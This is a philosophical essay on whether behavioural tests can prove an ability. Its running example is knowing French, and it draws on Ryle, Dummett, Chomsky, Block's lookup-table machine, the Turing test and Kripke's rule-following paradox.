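# Can behavioural tests prove that someone, or an AI system, has an ability?

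## What knowing French is and what a test of it would have to show

In a behavioural test of ability, an examiner sets tasks and judges from the responses whether the subject can do a certain kind of thing. Driving tests, language certificates and most of the evaluations that developers run on AI systems work this way. Philosophers of mind and language have long asked how much such a test can establish. Their question concerns practical abilities, which are standing powers to do a kind of thing well over an open-ended range of occasions. Knowing French is a favourite example.

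Suppose an examiner must decide whether to certify that a stranger knows French. He has brought no diploma, and she doesn't know where he grew up or how he learned whatever he has learned. She may talk to him, give him newspapers to read, play him recordings and ask him to write letters, for as long as she likes. Could anything he does in her office prove that he knows French?

### Why the ability is hard to test

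An examiner can check that a child knows the multiplication table up to twelve times twelve by asking for all 144 products, but she can't check that someone knows French by asking about every sentence. A speaker can always lengthen a sentence by adding another clause, so the number of possible sentences is unlimited, and many that a speaker will meet next week have never been written or spoken. Competent speakers can cope with these new sentences and even judge what they mean. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* gives this ability as a possible reason for crediting them with knowledge that they had before anyone asked. Any test of French therefore covers only a small part of the task family, which is the whole range of tasks that the claim "he knows French" covers.

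The lowest level of the Common European Framework of Reference for Languages, the scale European schools and authorities use to grade learners, is A1. The Council of Europe's *CEFR* (2020) describes A1 as "the lowest level of generative language use", at which learners can put together simple questions and answers and no longer depend on a small stock of rehearsed phrases. People below A1 can still greet someone, give the date, fill in a form with their name and address, or buy bread with the help of pointing. Someone who did all this without a mistake would have shown only that they knew some set phrases.

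People also show that they know French in too many ways for any one of them to define the ability. They may gossip in it, read a lease, laugh at a pun or wince at the mistake when a colleague says *le table*, but any of these can be missing. An examiner may meet someone who enjoys reading Flaubert but can't order lunch in French. The Council of Europe regards almost every learner's profile as uneven, and adults are often far stronger in reading than in other skills.

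The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) defines an ability as a power that relates an agent to an action. Understanding a sentence is not typically an action, so this definition counts the power to speak French as an ability but not the power to understand it. Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, uses the word more widely, to cover things that happen in a person without any intention, such as taking in a street sign while walking past. In everyday talk, knowing French includes understanding it, so we need the wider use. But the narrow definition still points to a difference that matters in the examiner's office. She can hear the stranger speak, but she has to infer that he understands from something else he does, and he could nod without understanding.

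Knowledge of French also comes in degrees. Jaster grades abilities by achievement, which is the quality of what a person produces, and by reliability, which is the range of circumstances in which the person succeeds. One candidate may speak beautifully in a quiet room but be unable to cope with a bad telephone line, while another speaks clumsily but can communicate in every setting. Which of them has the better French depends on what the certificate is for.

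Finally, people who know French still know it when they aren't using it. In *The Concept of Mind*, Gilbert Ryle (1949) argued that a man can know French even if he fails to respond when asleep, drunk or in a panic, or can't follow a highly technical treatise. Ryle thought it enough that he will "ordinarily cope pretty well with the majority" of everyday French tasks. An examiner observes only episodes of French use, for a few hours at most, but has to certify an ability that persists between them.

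### Abilities, dispositions, masks and mimics

A French speaker still knows French while asleep, just as a glass is fragile even when nothing has struck it. Fragility is the stock example of a disposition, a property that we define by what its bearer would do in given conditions. According to the simplest formula, an object has the disposition to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C came about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) sets out this formula and the objections to it. People also have dispositions that involve French, such as a tendency to swear in French after hitting a thumb.

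That disposition is not the ability to speak French, and someone with the ability may have no disposition to use it. A diplomat may know the language perfectly but refuse on principle to speak it. Jaster makes the same point about handstands, which plenty of people can do but show no tendency to do. Some dispositions are also not abilities. *Are Abilities Dispositions?* mentions the disposition to get angry when provoked, which nobody would ordinarily count as an ability.

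If abilities are dispositions, the natural account is that a person has the ability to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. Jaster rejects this account, partly because it doesn't allow for degrees of ability, and proposes that an agent has the ability to do something when she succeeds in a large enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to do it. Philosophers have not settled which account is right. On either one, the examiner needs the stranger to be trying, since a shrug from a man who is making no effort is poor evidence about his French.

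The "relevant possible situations" in Jaster's formula need not include the present one, and philosophers use this point to distinguish general from specific abilities. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a trained tennis player has the general ability to serve even when she is miles from a court and has no racquet. When she is standing on the service line with a racquet and ball, she also has the specific ability. Similarly, a Frenchwoman with her mouth full still knows French, though she briefly can't speak it.

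The certificate concerns the general ability, but the examiner observes only specific performances, such as the stranger managing one question in her office on a Tuesday morning. One or two successes are not enough to establish the general ability. The legal philosopher Tony Honoré, quoted by Jaster, remarked that a typist who says she can type sixty words a minute means more than that she once did so by a fluke. General abilities can also be narrow. Some learners can hold a conversation with their own patient teacher but with hardly anyone else, and an examiner who happened to speak like that teacher would overestimate their French.

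Two kinds of interference, masks and mimics, can make test answers misleading about ability. A mask stops an ability from showing although the subject still has it. The textbook case is packing material that keeps a fragile glass from breaking when struck. The bread is a mask, and so are exhaustion, a badly worded question, and resentment at having to sit the test. A mimic produces the right behaviour without the ability. The philosopher David Lewis imagined a man who hates styrofoam and tears apart any styrofoam dish he hears someone strike. The dish breaks when struck, as a fragile thing would, but it is not fragile. In a French test, a mimic might be a Parisian supplying answers through an earpiece, a set of memorised answers, or lucky guesses on a multiple-choice paper. A mask leads to a false negative, where someone who has the ability fails, and a mimic leads to a false positive, where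 someone who lacks it passes. This is one reason why passes and fails need separate treatment.

Some philosophers, among them Sungho Choi, reject this description of masks. They say that the glass in its packing is no longer disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without the packing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the reply that an identical glass standing unprotected next to it is surely fragile, and that fragility should depend only on the glass. This reply is persuasive for French, because a woman does not forget the language when her mouth is full. Yet Choi's description suits some purposes better. An ambulance service that needs someone to take emergency calls in French has no use for an ability that disappears under stress, and would do well to test for French under stress.

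A test could also create the ability it is meant to detect. The same encyclopedia entry describes a device, imagined by the philosopher C. B. Martin, that senses when someone is about to touch a dead wire and makes the wire live. Similarly, a two-year examination with helpful corrections would teach a quick learner French. The examiner could then truthfully certify that the learner knew French at the end, but still wouldn't know whether he had known it at the start.

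Following Noam Chomsky, linguists call the underlying knowledge of a language *competence* and its use on particular occasions *performance*. When a tired speaker loses track of a sentence, their performance lapses but their competence is intact. In the traditional view of language testing, an examiner uses visible performance as partial evidence of hidden competence. The Council of Europe deliberately moved away from this view. Its framework consists of "can do" descriptions of tasks, an approach first developed for judging trainee nurses, and it treats competence as existing only when people use the language. Taken literally, that would mean Ryle's sleeper has no competence until he wakes up. The view is easier to defend as advice that examiners should describe what a person can do with the language without guessing at the mechanism behind it.

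### Where to draw the line

The framework has six levels: A1 and A2 for the "basic user", B1 and B2 for the "independent user", and C1 and C2 for the "proficient user". The Council of Europe compares them to the colours of a rainbow, because both divide a continuum by convention. The upper limit is also conventional, since C2 describes very successful learners rather than an idealised native speaker, and professional interpreters work well above it.

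Some disagreements over who knows French are mainly about which level should count as knowing it. Suppose the stranger is a solid B1, who can deal with his landlord and describe his job but gets lost in a newspaper editorial. The examiner may say that he knows French and her colleague that he doesn't, even though they agree about every task he can and cannot do. Jaster explains such cases by comparing "can" with "tall". A bad driver may be right to say "yes, I can drive" when someone needs a car moved across an empty car park, and right to say "no" when it has to cross a crowded city. The French state also sets several thresholds. According to Réfugiés.info's *Take the TEF-IRN French language test*, its integration requirement is A2, a ten-year residence permit requires B1, and citizenship requires B2, so the stranger meets the language requirement for the permit but not for citizenship.

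A pass mark can also be set where some native speakers fail. French public television gave the citizenship examination to ten volunteers who were native French speakers born in France, most of them under thirty and with university degrees. Two failed, according to Ara's *France imposes controversial French exam*, and so could not have obtained their own nationality. Five failed the written test, according to Proto Thema's *The tests for a residence permit in France are so difficult* (2025). Ten people are too few to show how often this would happen, and volunteers with nothing at stake may not have tried very hard. Still, these people clearly know French, so it is sensible to conclude that the written paper demands more than that, perhaps school composition or practice at examinations.

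Even if everyone agrees that "knows French" should mean B1, the examiner still has to find out whether this man can do what B1 describes or only appears to.

### What "conclusive" could mean

People who ask for conclusive evidence on that question may have any of three standards in mind. The most demanding is a logical guarantee, which requires that it be logically impossible to give all the stranger's answers without knowing French. No later discovery, such as an earpiece or a confession, could then overturn the certificate.

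Proof beyond reasonable doubt, the standard in criminal courts, requires less. Once the examiner has talked with the stranger for a week on subjects she chose, and has checked the stranger's ears for a receiver, she has no serious rival explanation left. She can still invent one, such as an unknown kind of transmitter, but she has no reason to believe it.

Evidence can also be good enough for a decision, and how good it has to be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Twenty minutes of conversation may be enough for someone hiring a summer waiter, but a court that needs an interpreter for a murder trial should require far more. Official certificates provide this kind of evidence. Réfugiés.info notes that results of the French residence and citizenship test expire after two years, which makes sense for a document used to make decisions, since people lose languages they do not use.

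The philosophical dispute is about the demanding standard, by which evidence is conclusive if no possible further evidence would overturn the verdict. From here on, "conclusive" has this meaning unless qualified. There are three competing views of the examiner's position.

Ryle and the philosopher of language Michael Dummett developed, in different ways, the view that behaviour settles whether someone knows French. On this view, knowing French is just being able to do what French speakers do with it, so there is nothing else for a test to miss, and the right series of questions could prove that the stranger knows French.

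On the view that the cause of the behaviour also counts, the stranger knows French only if his answers come from a command of the language. He could produce the same answers in another way, such as from an enormous store of prepared replies, so the examiner also needs evidence about how he arrives at them, however many questions she asks.

One view is that tests establish an ability up to a stated chance of error. On this view, the examiner's questions are a sample from the task family, and the candidate's score on them supports an estimate of how he would do on the rest. By asking more and better-chosen questions, the examiner can reduce the chance of certifying someone who doesn't know French, but never to zero.

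## The view that behaviour settles the question

Ryle based his claim that a man knows French if he ordinarily copes with it on a general account of knowing how to do something. In *The Concept of Mind*, he argued against the idea that people act intelligently by first consulting rules in their heads and then following them. He objected that people can also consult rules well or badly. If doing anything well required consulting rules first, then consulting them well would require an earlier consultation, and so on, so nobody could ever start. He concluded that knowing how to do something is a disposition, and that the intelligence lies in the way the person acts.

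Ryle thought that knowing how to do something was more like hardness than brittleness. Glass shows its brittleness in one way, by shattering. A hard object resists pressure, makes a sharp sound when struck, hurts anyone who walks into it, and so on indefinitely. Someone who knows French can similarly show it in indefinitely many ways, so we should not expect a single performance to define that knowledge. Ryle also thought there was nothing further to look for behind how a speaker reads, answers, jokes and corrects himself.

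Ryle also explained that observers tell skill from luck by looking at more of a person's behaviour. A single bull's-eye may be a fluke, so we watch whether the marksman can hit the target again when the wind gets up, and we consider his record, his excuses for the misses and the advice he gives to the person beside him. None of these is decisive alone, but Ryle thought that a fairly small and varied collection of them usually puts the matter beyond question. In a similar example of Ryle's, a drunk man makes a brilliant chess move. Onlookers put it down to luck if most of his other moves break the rules and he can't say what threat the move answered.

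In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined one person writing down 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 while another watches and suddenly exclaims that he can continue the series. The watcher may have tried out formulas until he hit on n² + n − 1, noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10, recognised the series, or simply felt that it was easy and written 41. Wittgenstein argued that none of these experiences is the understanding itself, since the formula could occur to someone who didn't know how to use it. Whether the watcher was right to say "now I can go on" depends on the circumstances, such as his having learned algebra and used similar formulas before. A candidate in a French test may likewise feel that he has followed a radio bulletin, then discover that he hasn't when the examiner asks about it.

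### Dummett's argument

Michael Dummett, an Oxford philosopher of language and logic, took from Wittgenstein the idea that meaning is use. On this view, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Dummett (1925—2011)*, knowing a word's meaning is understanding it, and understanding it is being able to use it correctly. In "What is a Theory of Meaning? (II)" (1976), Dummett held that anyone who says speakers know meanings must specify what would count as showing that knowledge. He developed the point in a 1978 lecture, *What Do I Know When I Know a Language?*

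The lecture opposes an old and natural picture of language as a code, in which people have thoughts first, put them into words, and rely on their hearers to turn the words back into thoughts, as a telephone converts a voice into a signal and back. Understanding would then happen during decoding, where no one else can observe it. Dummett argued that associating a concept with a word can't mean that the concept comes into the speaker's mind when she hears the word. At most, something like an image could come into her mind, and we would still have to explain what makes it an image of that concept. To grasp the concept *square*, a person must at least be able to tell square things from others, and one way of showing this is to call the right things "square". Dummett also used Wittgenstein's example of a dog, which can expect its master to come home but not to come home next week, because nothing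 it could do would show that expectation.

His case for saying that understanding must be able to show itself runs roughly as follows.

1. Children learn their first language from the way people around them use it, and adults judge from a child's own use whether she has learned a word.
2. Two people communicate only if the hearer gives the speaker's words the sense that the speaker intended. If this depended on matching processes hidden inside them, their understanding each other would be a hypothesis about those processes.
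3. Suppose that nobody could ever conclusively verify the hypothesis. Communication would then rest on faith, because one of them might always have attached different senses to the words.
4. Suppose instead that people could verify it, by asking the speaker to explain or by noticing how he uses the words elsewhere. His use of the language would then display his understanding, and the hidden process would have no part in explaining what understanding is.
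5. Whatever belongs to understanding must therefore be able to show itself in use, so nothing in it can stay hidden for good.

The weakest point is the choice between steps 3 and 4, which ignores that people often have excellent evidence for a hypothesis they can't conclusively verify. If I have watched a friend apply "square" correctly to hundreds of objects, my belief that she means what I mean is well supported, although her next use of the word could surprise me. The argument therefore doesn't show that hearers ever reach complete certainty about each other. It is more convincing against a difference in understanding that could never appear in anything a person says or does. Such a difference could play no part in teaching a language or communicating with it, and it would be odd for an examiner to refuse a certificate because of it.

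Dummett used the requirement to argue against realism, the view that a statement can be true even if nobody could ever have evidence for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*, he argued that nothing in people's linguistic behaviour gives evidence of the links between mind and world that realists need, and that nobody could learn a language if understanding depended on such links. He went on to question some laws of classical logic. An examiner can accept that knowledge of French must be able to show itself without accepting these further conclusions.

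### Why speaking Spanish is unlike swimming

Dummett denied that understanding a language is an ability much like swimming, even if it shows itself in use. He recalled a P. G. Wodehouse character who, asked whether he speaks Spanish, replies that he doesn't know because he has never tried. The same reply about swimming would be less absurd. A person who falls into water for the first time might happen to make the right movements, and Dummett had heard that newborn babies do. People who can't swim also know what swimming is and can recognise it in others, so they can at least try. Someone who has never learned Spanish has nothing definite to try, because he doesn't know what speaking it consists in and couldn't tell for certain whether a stranger on a train was doing it.

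Dummett then imagined a woman who arrives in a Spanish-speaking country for the first time and simply starts speaking Spanish. If she knew what she was saying, it would be magic. It would also be magic if she merely heard the words coming out of her mouth, but then she would not know Spanish, even though she could speak it. Even this second case is consistent with the view that behaviour settles the question, because her behaviour includes more than her Spanish sentences. If a friend asks her in English what she has just said, she can't answer, and if a waiter asks her in Spanish to move her chair, she won't know what to do. To damage the view, an opponent would have to add that she gets all of this right too, and then explain what she still lacks.

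The difference from swimming led Dummett to distinguish degrees of awareness in skilled action. A cook who has memorised a recipe has explicit knowledge and can recite each step. A cyclist leans into a bend at an angle that depends on his speed and the tightness of the curve, but he may be unable to say so and may not recognise the formula when shown it. Dummett thought that language lies between these extremes, like the chess of someone who never hears the rules and learns only by having each illegal move corrected. Once she has learned, she will agree, perhaps after a little thought, that only the knight may jump over other pieces. Dummett called this implicit knowledge, which she shows partly by playing and partly by being ready to accept a correct statement of the rules.

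He had another reason for calling a speaker's knowledge implicit. People show explicit knowledge by stating it, but stating anything already requires a language. If we explained a speaker's understanding of French by his ability to recite a theory of French, we would still have to explain how he understood the recitation. The explanation would be circular if he recited the theory in French, and if he used another language, we would have to explain how he understood that one.

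Dummett's "use" also means more than producing the right sounds. He described a Martian who learns to predict human chess players' moves in detail without realising that the players are rational creatures. The Martian knows more than any player needs to know, yet he has no idea what makes a move legal or what it is to win. Dummett thought that a purely causal theory of speech would leave out the same sort of thing, because people speak for reasons. Tsai's *Can, or Should, Dummett Solve the Delivery Problem?* quotes Dummett's premise that "intention or motive in performing an action is always based upon knowledge". The stranger's questions, excuses and jokes therefore settle whether he knows French, which a mere record of noises would not do.

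Dummett later moved partly away from his starting point. The philosopher Heck notes that in the 1978 lecture Dummett heavily criticises the idea of a purely practical ability, which was central to an earlier paper, and that the idea is missing from his later work. In a letter to the *London Review of Books* in 1981, Dummett admitted to a hunch that speakers have genuine knowledge of their mother tongue, and that this knowledge is conscious even though they have not put it into words. He also came to doubt that implicit knowledge explains much. Tsai reports that he said knowledge explains an ability only if it supplies the relevant information when it is needed, and that nobody had an account of how implicit knowledge does this. Hanna, in *Swimming and Speaking Spanish*, argues that he should have kept to know-how. Both sides expect the knowledge to show in what the speaker does, so their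 disagreement matters less for testing than it may appear.

### What the view claims

The view that behaviour settles the question is a claim about what knowing French is. It doesn't imply that some finite list of performances logically guarantees the knowledge. Wittgenstein himself gave the best-known reason why no such list could. A teacher trains a pupil to keep adding 2, and the pupil correctly writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on for as long as the teacher checks. Past 1000, he writes 1004, 1008, 1012, and insists that he is going on in the same way. Everything he wrote up to 1000 fitted both the right rule and whatever he was following. Wittgenstein said that we can't set a number of correct terms after which a pupil must have mastered the series.

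Dummett's requirement implies that for every person who doesn't know French, some performance in some situation would reveal that they don't. It doesn't follow that a single list of performances would reveal this for every such person, since one might fail on the subjunctive and another in a conversation about plumbing. Passing any particular list also doesn't rule out failing on the next item.

Ryle's "beyond question" is therefore best read as proof beyond reasonable doubt rather than conclusive evidence. Defenders of the view can still hold, as their opponents do not, that any discovery that overturned the certificate would have to bear on what the stranger can do. Finding an earpiece matters because a Parisian supplied the answers through it, and the stranger could not have answered without it.

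Abilities that a person never had occasion to use are a problem for this position. In "Truth" (1959), Dummett discussed whether Jones, a man now dead who had never faced danger, was brave. Dummett saw no reason to insist that there must be a fact either way. Many people would say that there must be, and that Jones's character determined whether he was brave. The problem seldom arises so clearly with French, because people hardly ever learn a language without using it, but Chomsky found a version that does apply to language.

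### Chomsky's injured speaker

In a 1980 thought experiment, Noam Chomsky imagined an English speaker with brain damage that spares the language centres but prevents him from using English in speech, comprehension or even thought. Later the effects recede, and he recovers his English without further exposure to it. Chomsky concluded that the man had known English throughout, even while he lacked the ability to use it, so knowing English can't be the same as having that ability. *Grammars as objects of knowledge* (Tsohatzidis, 2020) quotes and criticises this thought experiment.

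In *Language and Problems of Knowledge*, a paper given in Madrid in 1986, Chomsky added the case of Smith, a patient with Parkinson's disease who loses all power to speak and understand until the drug L-Dopa restores it. If Smith's knowledge of English had disappeared, the drug must have recreated it from nothing, and it would be a strange coincidence that the drug produced English rather than Japanese. The same dose would have restored Japanese to a Japanese speaker, so something specific to Smith's language must have survived the illness.

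Chomsky's less persuasive example concerns Jones (not Dummett's Jones), who takes a course in public speaking. He gets better at using English but learns nothing new about it, so Chomsky inferred that his ability had changed while his knowledge stayed the same. But holding an audience's attention is a separate ability from knowing English, so a defender of the behavioural view can say that Jones improved only at the first.

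In a 1984 reply to the original thought experiment, the philosopher Anthony Kenny accepted that the injured patient still knew English, but asked why we shouldn't also say that the patient still had the capacity to speak it and was temporarily unable to exercise it. On this view, the injury is a mask, in the sense described in the previous section. Kenny (2013) describes the intellect as a capacity to acquire and exercise abilities such as the mastery of language, so he was used to separating a capacity from its exercise.

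Chomsky regarded this as a verbal trick. He agreed that a swimmer tied up in ropes keeps the ability to swim, but thought the patient's case was entirely different because the patient has lost the ability itself. He argued that Kenny had invented a new notion, "K-ability", and given it all the properties of knowledge, so it was no surprise that knowledge turned out to be K-ability. He added that Wittgenstein, whom Kenny admired, had warned against this kind of departure from ordinary usage.

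Ordinary usage seems to favour Kenny. Tsohatzidis points out that a footballer can't play while asleep, yet nobody would say he loses his skill every night and regains it every morning without training. What stops the sleeping footballer is internal, as it is for the patient, so Chomsky can't treat the patient as a different case just because nothing external stops him. Chomsky's example does refute the view that knowing English is the same as being able to use it now. Ryle never held that view, since his French speaker still knows French while asleep or drunk.

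Still, we can learn something from the objection about what sustains an ability. Two injured patients might both be unable to use or understand a word, though one would recover her English without help and the other would have to relearn it from the beginning. No question a doctor asked them today could distinguish them. Dummett's requirement allows for this, provided the difference can show later. But if both patients die that night, it seems right to say that the first still knew English, and a defender of the behavioural view can say so only by appealing to what she would have done if she had recovered. The condition of her brain makes that claim about her recovery true. Chomsky is right that her knowledge persists because something inside her persists, and this is what interests a linguist who wants to explain language.

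It doesn't follow that we could identify those structures as knowledge of English without considering what they enable a person to do. Tsohatzidis tries to prove that we couldn't with the example of a child of English-speaking parents who suffers a similar injury a few weeks after birth, never speaks, understands or thinks in any language, and dies at ten. He says the child obviously never knew English, even if a post-mortem found well-developed language centres. Most people would agree, but Chomsky can easily answer the example. He holds that a language develops in the brain under particular external conditions, and a child who could take in no English would presumably never have developed it.

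A better test is a pill that gives knowledge of Spanish to anyone who swallows it, which Chomsky and Kenny both accept as possible in principle. Suppose that a man takes the pill at bedtime and dies before waking. He never used Spanish, yet it is reasonable to say that he knew it for a few hours, because he would have spoken it if someone had woken him. Tsohatzidis is therefore wrong if he means that knowledge requires some actual performance, past or future. But we call the pill's effect knowledge of Spanish, rather than of Japanese or of no language at all, because of what the man could have said and understood, so Chomsky's attack does not defeat the behavioural view on that point.

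Chomsky's patient has the knowledge but does not show it in his behaviour. His case shows that an examiner may wrongly fail someone, but it gives her no reason to distrust a pass. An opponent who wants to cast doubt on a pass needs a case in which something behaves as if it had the knowledge but lacks it, such as Ned Block's imaginary machine that converses by looking up stored replies.

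## The view that the cause of the behaviour also counts

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block used his machine, which gives the right answers in the wrong way, to argue that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the information processing that produces it. By "intelligent" he meant able to think or reason, however well or badly. He was arguing against Dummett, among others, who had written that if a robot behaved in all the ways essential to a speaker, we could credit it with implicit knowledge of the language as rightly as we credit a human being.

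### The definition Block attacked

Block started from the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). An interrogator types questions to a computer and a person, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is the computer. Block objected that if we define intelligence as passing this test, we treat the test as infallible and can't ask whether a computer passed by accident. Defining intelligence as a disposition to pass allows for accidents but still depends on the judges, who may be gullible. Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, for example, fooled many people in short conversations by responding to key words. It answered any mention of a father with a line such as "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?"

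Block strengthened the definition for his opponents. He removed the judges and assumed, for the sake of argument, that a "sensible" reply could be defined without circularity. He also replaced "disposition" with "capacity", so that a clever woman who pretends to be stupid still counts as intelligent. Conversational intelligence then becomes the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". The behavioural view of French is much the same, but with remarks and replies in French.

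### The tree of stored conversations

If the test lasts an hour and both sides type, the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite, because people can only type so much in an hour. Block imagined a team of programmers, with as much time as they need, listing every conversation in which the machine's replies make sense. To keep those replies consistent, they write what Block's Aunt Bertha might say.

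When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine searches the list for conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the interrogator answers, the machine searches again for conversations that begin with all three sentences, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up.

In a smaller version, the programmers write only one reply to each remark and arrange the conversations as a tree. The tree starts with a branch for every possible opening remark, and after each reply it divides again for everything the interrogator might say next. The machine follows the branch that matches what the interrogator types. It needs no separate memory, because its place in the tree depends on the whole conversation so far. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, gives the example of a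 judge who says that his name is Pradeep and later asks the machine what it is. The machine answers "Pradeep" because that reply lies on a branch where the judge has given that name, and a judge called Michio would have led it down a different branch. McDermott adds that the programmers must also store pauses, since Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702.

The tree grows very quickly. If the interrogator has only 1,000 possible remarks to choose from at each turn, there are 1,000 branches after one turn, a million after two and 10³⁰ after ten. Each further turn multiplies the tree by a thousand, whereas a person who can converse for ten turns needs to learn nothing more to manage an eleventh. Nobody could build such a machine, but Block needed it only to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition of the concept of intelligence.

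If the programmers have done their work properly, the machine replies sensibly to whatever the interrogator types, so it passes every test of up to an hour and is intelligent by the repaired definition. According to Block, it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block concluded that the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and that behaviour produced by this kind of processing is not intelligent.

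Block compared the machine with a two-way radio, which also gives sensible replies that someone else thought of. But the person at the other end of a radio has to hear the question, as would the Parisian at the other end of the stranger's earpiece, while nobody hears the questions put to the machine. The stored replies are part of the machine, so we can't dismiss its answers as outside help.

The computing pioneers Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had described a similar machine in 1956, which used everything said so far to look up its next response in a "dictionary". McDermott quotes their conclusion that a definition of thinking must involve "the manner in which the machine arrives at its responses".

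John Searle's Chinese room argument, from 1980, is a different objection. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself in a room, following written instructions for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols, so that people outside receive fluent answers. He concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. Block, by contrast, thought that some programs would be intelligent and that his own machine fails because its processing is so simple.

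### How far the machine damages the behavioural view

Block noted that a person could play the machine's part by memorising replies in Chinese while understanding only English. Suppose the stranger has memorised a tree of French replies this way, and remarks correctly that it always rains in Lille without knowing that he has mentioned rain. A defender of the behavioural view can answer that the stranger, like Dummett's magical Spanish speaker, couldn't translate his own remark.

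Block answered this by imagining a robot whose eyes work like film cameras, producing a series of pictures made of black and white dots. The number of possible pictures is finite, so the number of possible sequences in a given time is finite too. If the robot's other senses worked similarly, programmers could in principle store a movement for every sequence of sights, sounds and touches. The robot would translate its own remarks on request and move its chair when a waiter asked it to. It would do everything correctly just by looking up entries in a table.

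Each tree has a fixed length, so a long enough conversation would expose the machine. An examiner could catch an hour-long tree by talking for more than an hour. Block replied that programmers could write a tree long enough for a conversation of any given length, and that people can't go on forever either, because they die. If an opponent answers that people could go on indefinitely with unlimited memory and lifespan, Block says that she is now talking about mechanisms inside the speaker, which is what he wanted her to admit. This is a good answer if the tree covers a human lifetime, but it is weaker for an hour-long tree, because a machine that can converse in French for only an hour arguably lacks the open-ended ability.

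McDermott questions whether the tree is as stupid as it looks. He imagines actors who improvise Aunt Bertha's replies one turn ahead, preparing an answer to every remark the judge could make next. The judge is plainly talking to the actors, with a short delay. The actors could work two turns ahead, or a whole hour, and McDermott sees no point at which the judge would no longer be talking to them. He therefore disqualifies any tree that people wrote by imagining the conversations.

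A tree could also be made from a program, such as a computer model of Aunt Bertha's mind, if scientists had one. The model can pass through only finitely many states in an hour, so an automatic procedure could convert it into a tree. McDermott argues that the tree would just be an optimised version of the model, and that anyone who calls the model intelligent should say the same of the tree. This last step is doubtful, because a multiplication table printed with a calculator doesn't do any multiplying. McDermott's argument does show that it isn't enough to attribute the intelligence to the programmers. Block conceded this in a footnote, saying that the machine would be equally unintelligent if it had arisen by cosmic accident, because its processing would be equally elementary.

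In his introduction to Turing's paper, Jack Copeland objects that Turing offered a criterion for thinking and said explicitly that it was not a definition. A definition has to hold in every possible world, so a merely possible machine can refute it. Turing needed to claim only that whatever passes his test in the actual world thinks. Similarly, Block's machine shows that no conversation, however long, logically guarantees that the stranger knows French. But an examiner who will never meet such a machine has little reason to doubt a fluent stranger because of it, though she should guard against the much smaller stores of memorised answers that real candidates bring.

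### Kripke's deviant rule

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the American philosopher and logician Saul Kripke raised a doubt about ordinary speakers by developing Wittgenstein's example of the pupil who is told to keep adding 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out his argument and the main replies.

Suppose that you have never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57 and you answer 125. A sceptic tells you that the answer is 5, because by "plus" you have always meant a different function, which Kripke called quus:

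- *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57
- *x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise

Every sum you have ever done fits both functions. Kripke agreed that the sceptic's suggestion is crazy, but he asked what fact about you makes it false, even if you had a perfect memory and knew everything about your own mind and behaviour. It doesn't help to recall that you learned to add by counting out two heaps and then counting them together, because the sceptic can say that by "count" you meant something equally strange.

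The natural reply, which a follower of Ryle would give, is that you were disposed to answer 125 if anyone had asked. Kripke objected that your dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them, so you have no disposition to give their sum. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from addition only for those numbers, and your dispositions will again fit both functions.

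Kripke also objected that people are disposed to make mistakes. Suppose Smith always forgets to carry, so she says that 19 + 19 is 28. If her dispositions determined what she meant by "plus", 28 would be the right answer to the question as she understood it, and she could never be systematically wrong. Similarly, if a learner always says *j'ai allé* instead of *je suis allé* for "I went", we say that he is making a mistake in French, not that he is speaking a different language perfectly. Kripke thought this pointed to a general difficulty, since what someone means bears on how she *should* answer, and a disposition only on how she *would*.

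Simon Blackburn replied to the point about finitude that a glass is disposed to break in infinitely many places, including Alpha Centauri, although it would decay before anyone could get it there. A person might likewise be disposed to add numbers she will never reach. Paul Boghossian answered that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri without changing, but a person would need a brain perhaps as big as the universe to add the longest numbers. With such a brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, and nobody thinks this gives her the potential to be world champion now.

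To deal with mistakes, Jared Warren proposed counting only the answers someone stably gives in normal conditions, when she isn't drunk, exhausted or otherwise impaired. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that he still has to explain, without assuming that she means addition, why a clear-headed person who gives the sum is answering correctly by her own rule rather than making a mistake about quus. Båve, in *Semantic Dispositionalism Without Exceptions*, argues that Kripke chose too demanding a disposition. Nobody would say that understanding "prime" requires being able to tell of every number whether it is prime. Båve works out his alternative for the word "and". A person understands it if she would make obvious inferences, such as from "snow is white and grass is green" to "snow is white". This deals well with mistakes, because hardly anyone gets these inferences wrong. A sceptic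 could still ask what makes the person's understanding extend to sentences too long for her to consider.

David Lewis accepted the naive answer that addition is the more natural thing to mean, because adding works the same way when the numbers get big and quadding does not. Boghossian doubted that any notion of naturalness applies to both properties of objects and mathematical functions. Kripke found it intolerable to conclude that nobody means anything. He suggested on Wittgenstein's behalf that we say someone means addition when her answers agree with ours often enough and her mistakes are not bizarre. Language examiners judge candidates in a similar way.

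### A deviant French

A language could match French in every sentence that any examiner has so far tried on the stranger, but differ in that *ne … pas* stops meaning "not" whenever a sentence mentions a lighthouse. The stranger's perfect score would fit both languages. Kowalenko (2003), in *The Goodman-Kripke Paradox*, likens this kind of problem to fitting a curve to data, since many curves pass through the same points but differ between and beyond them.

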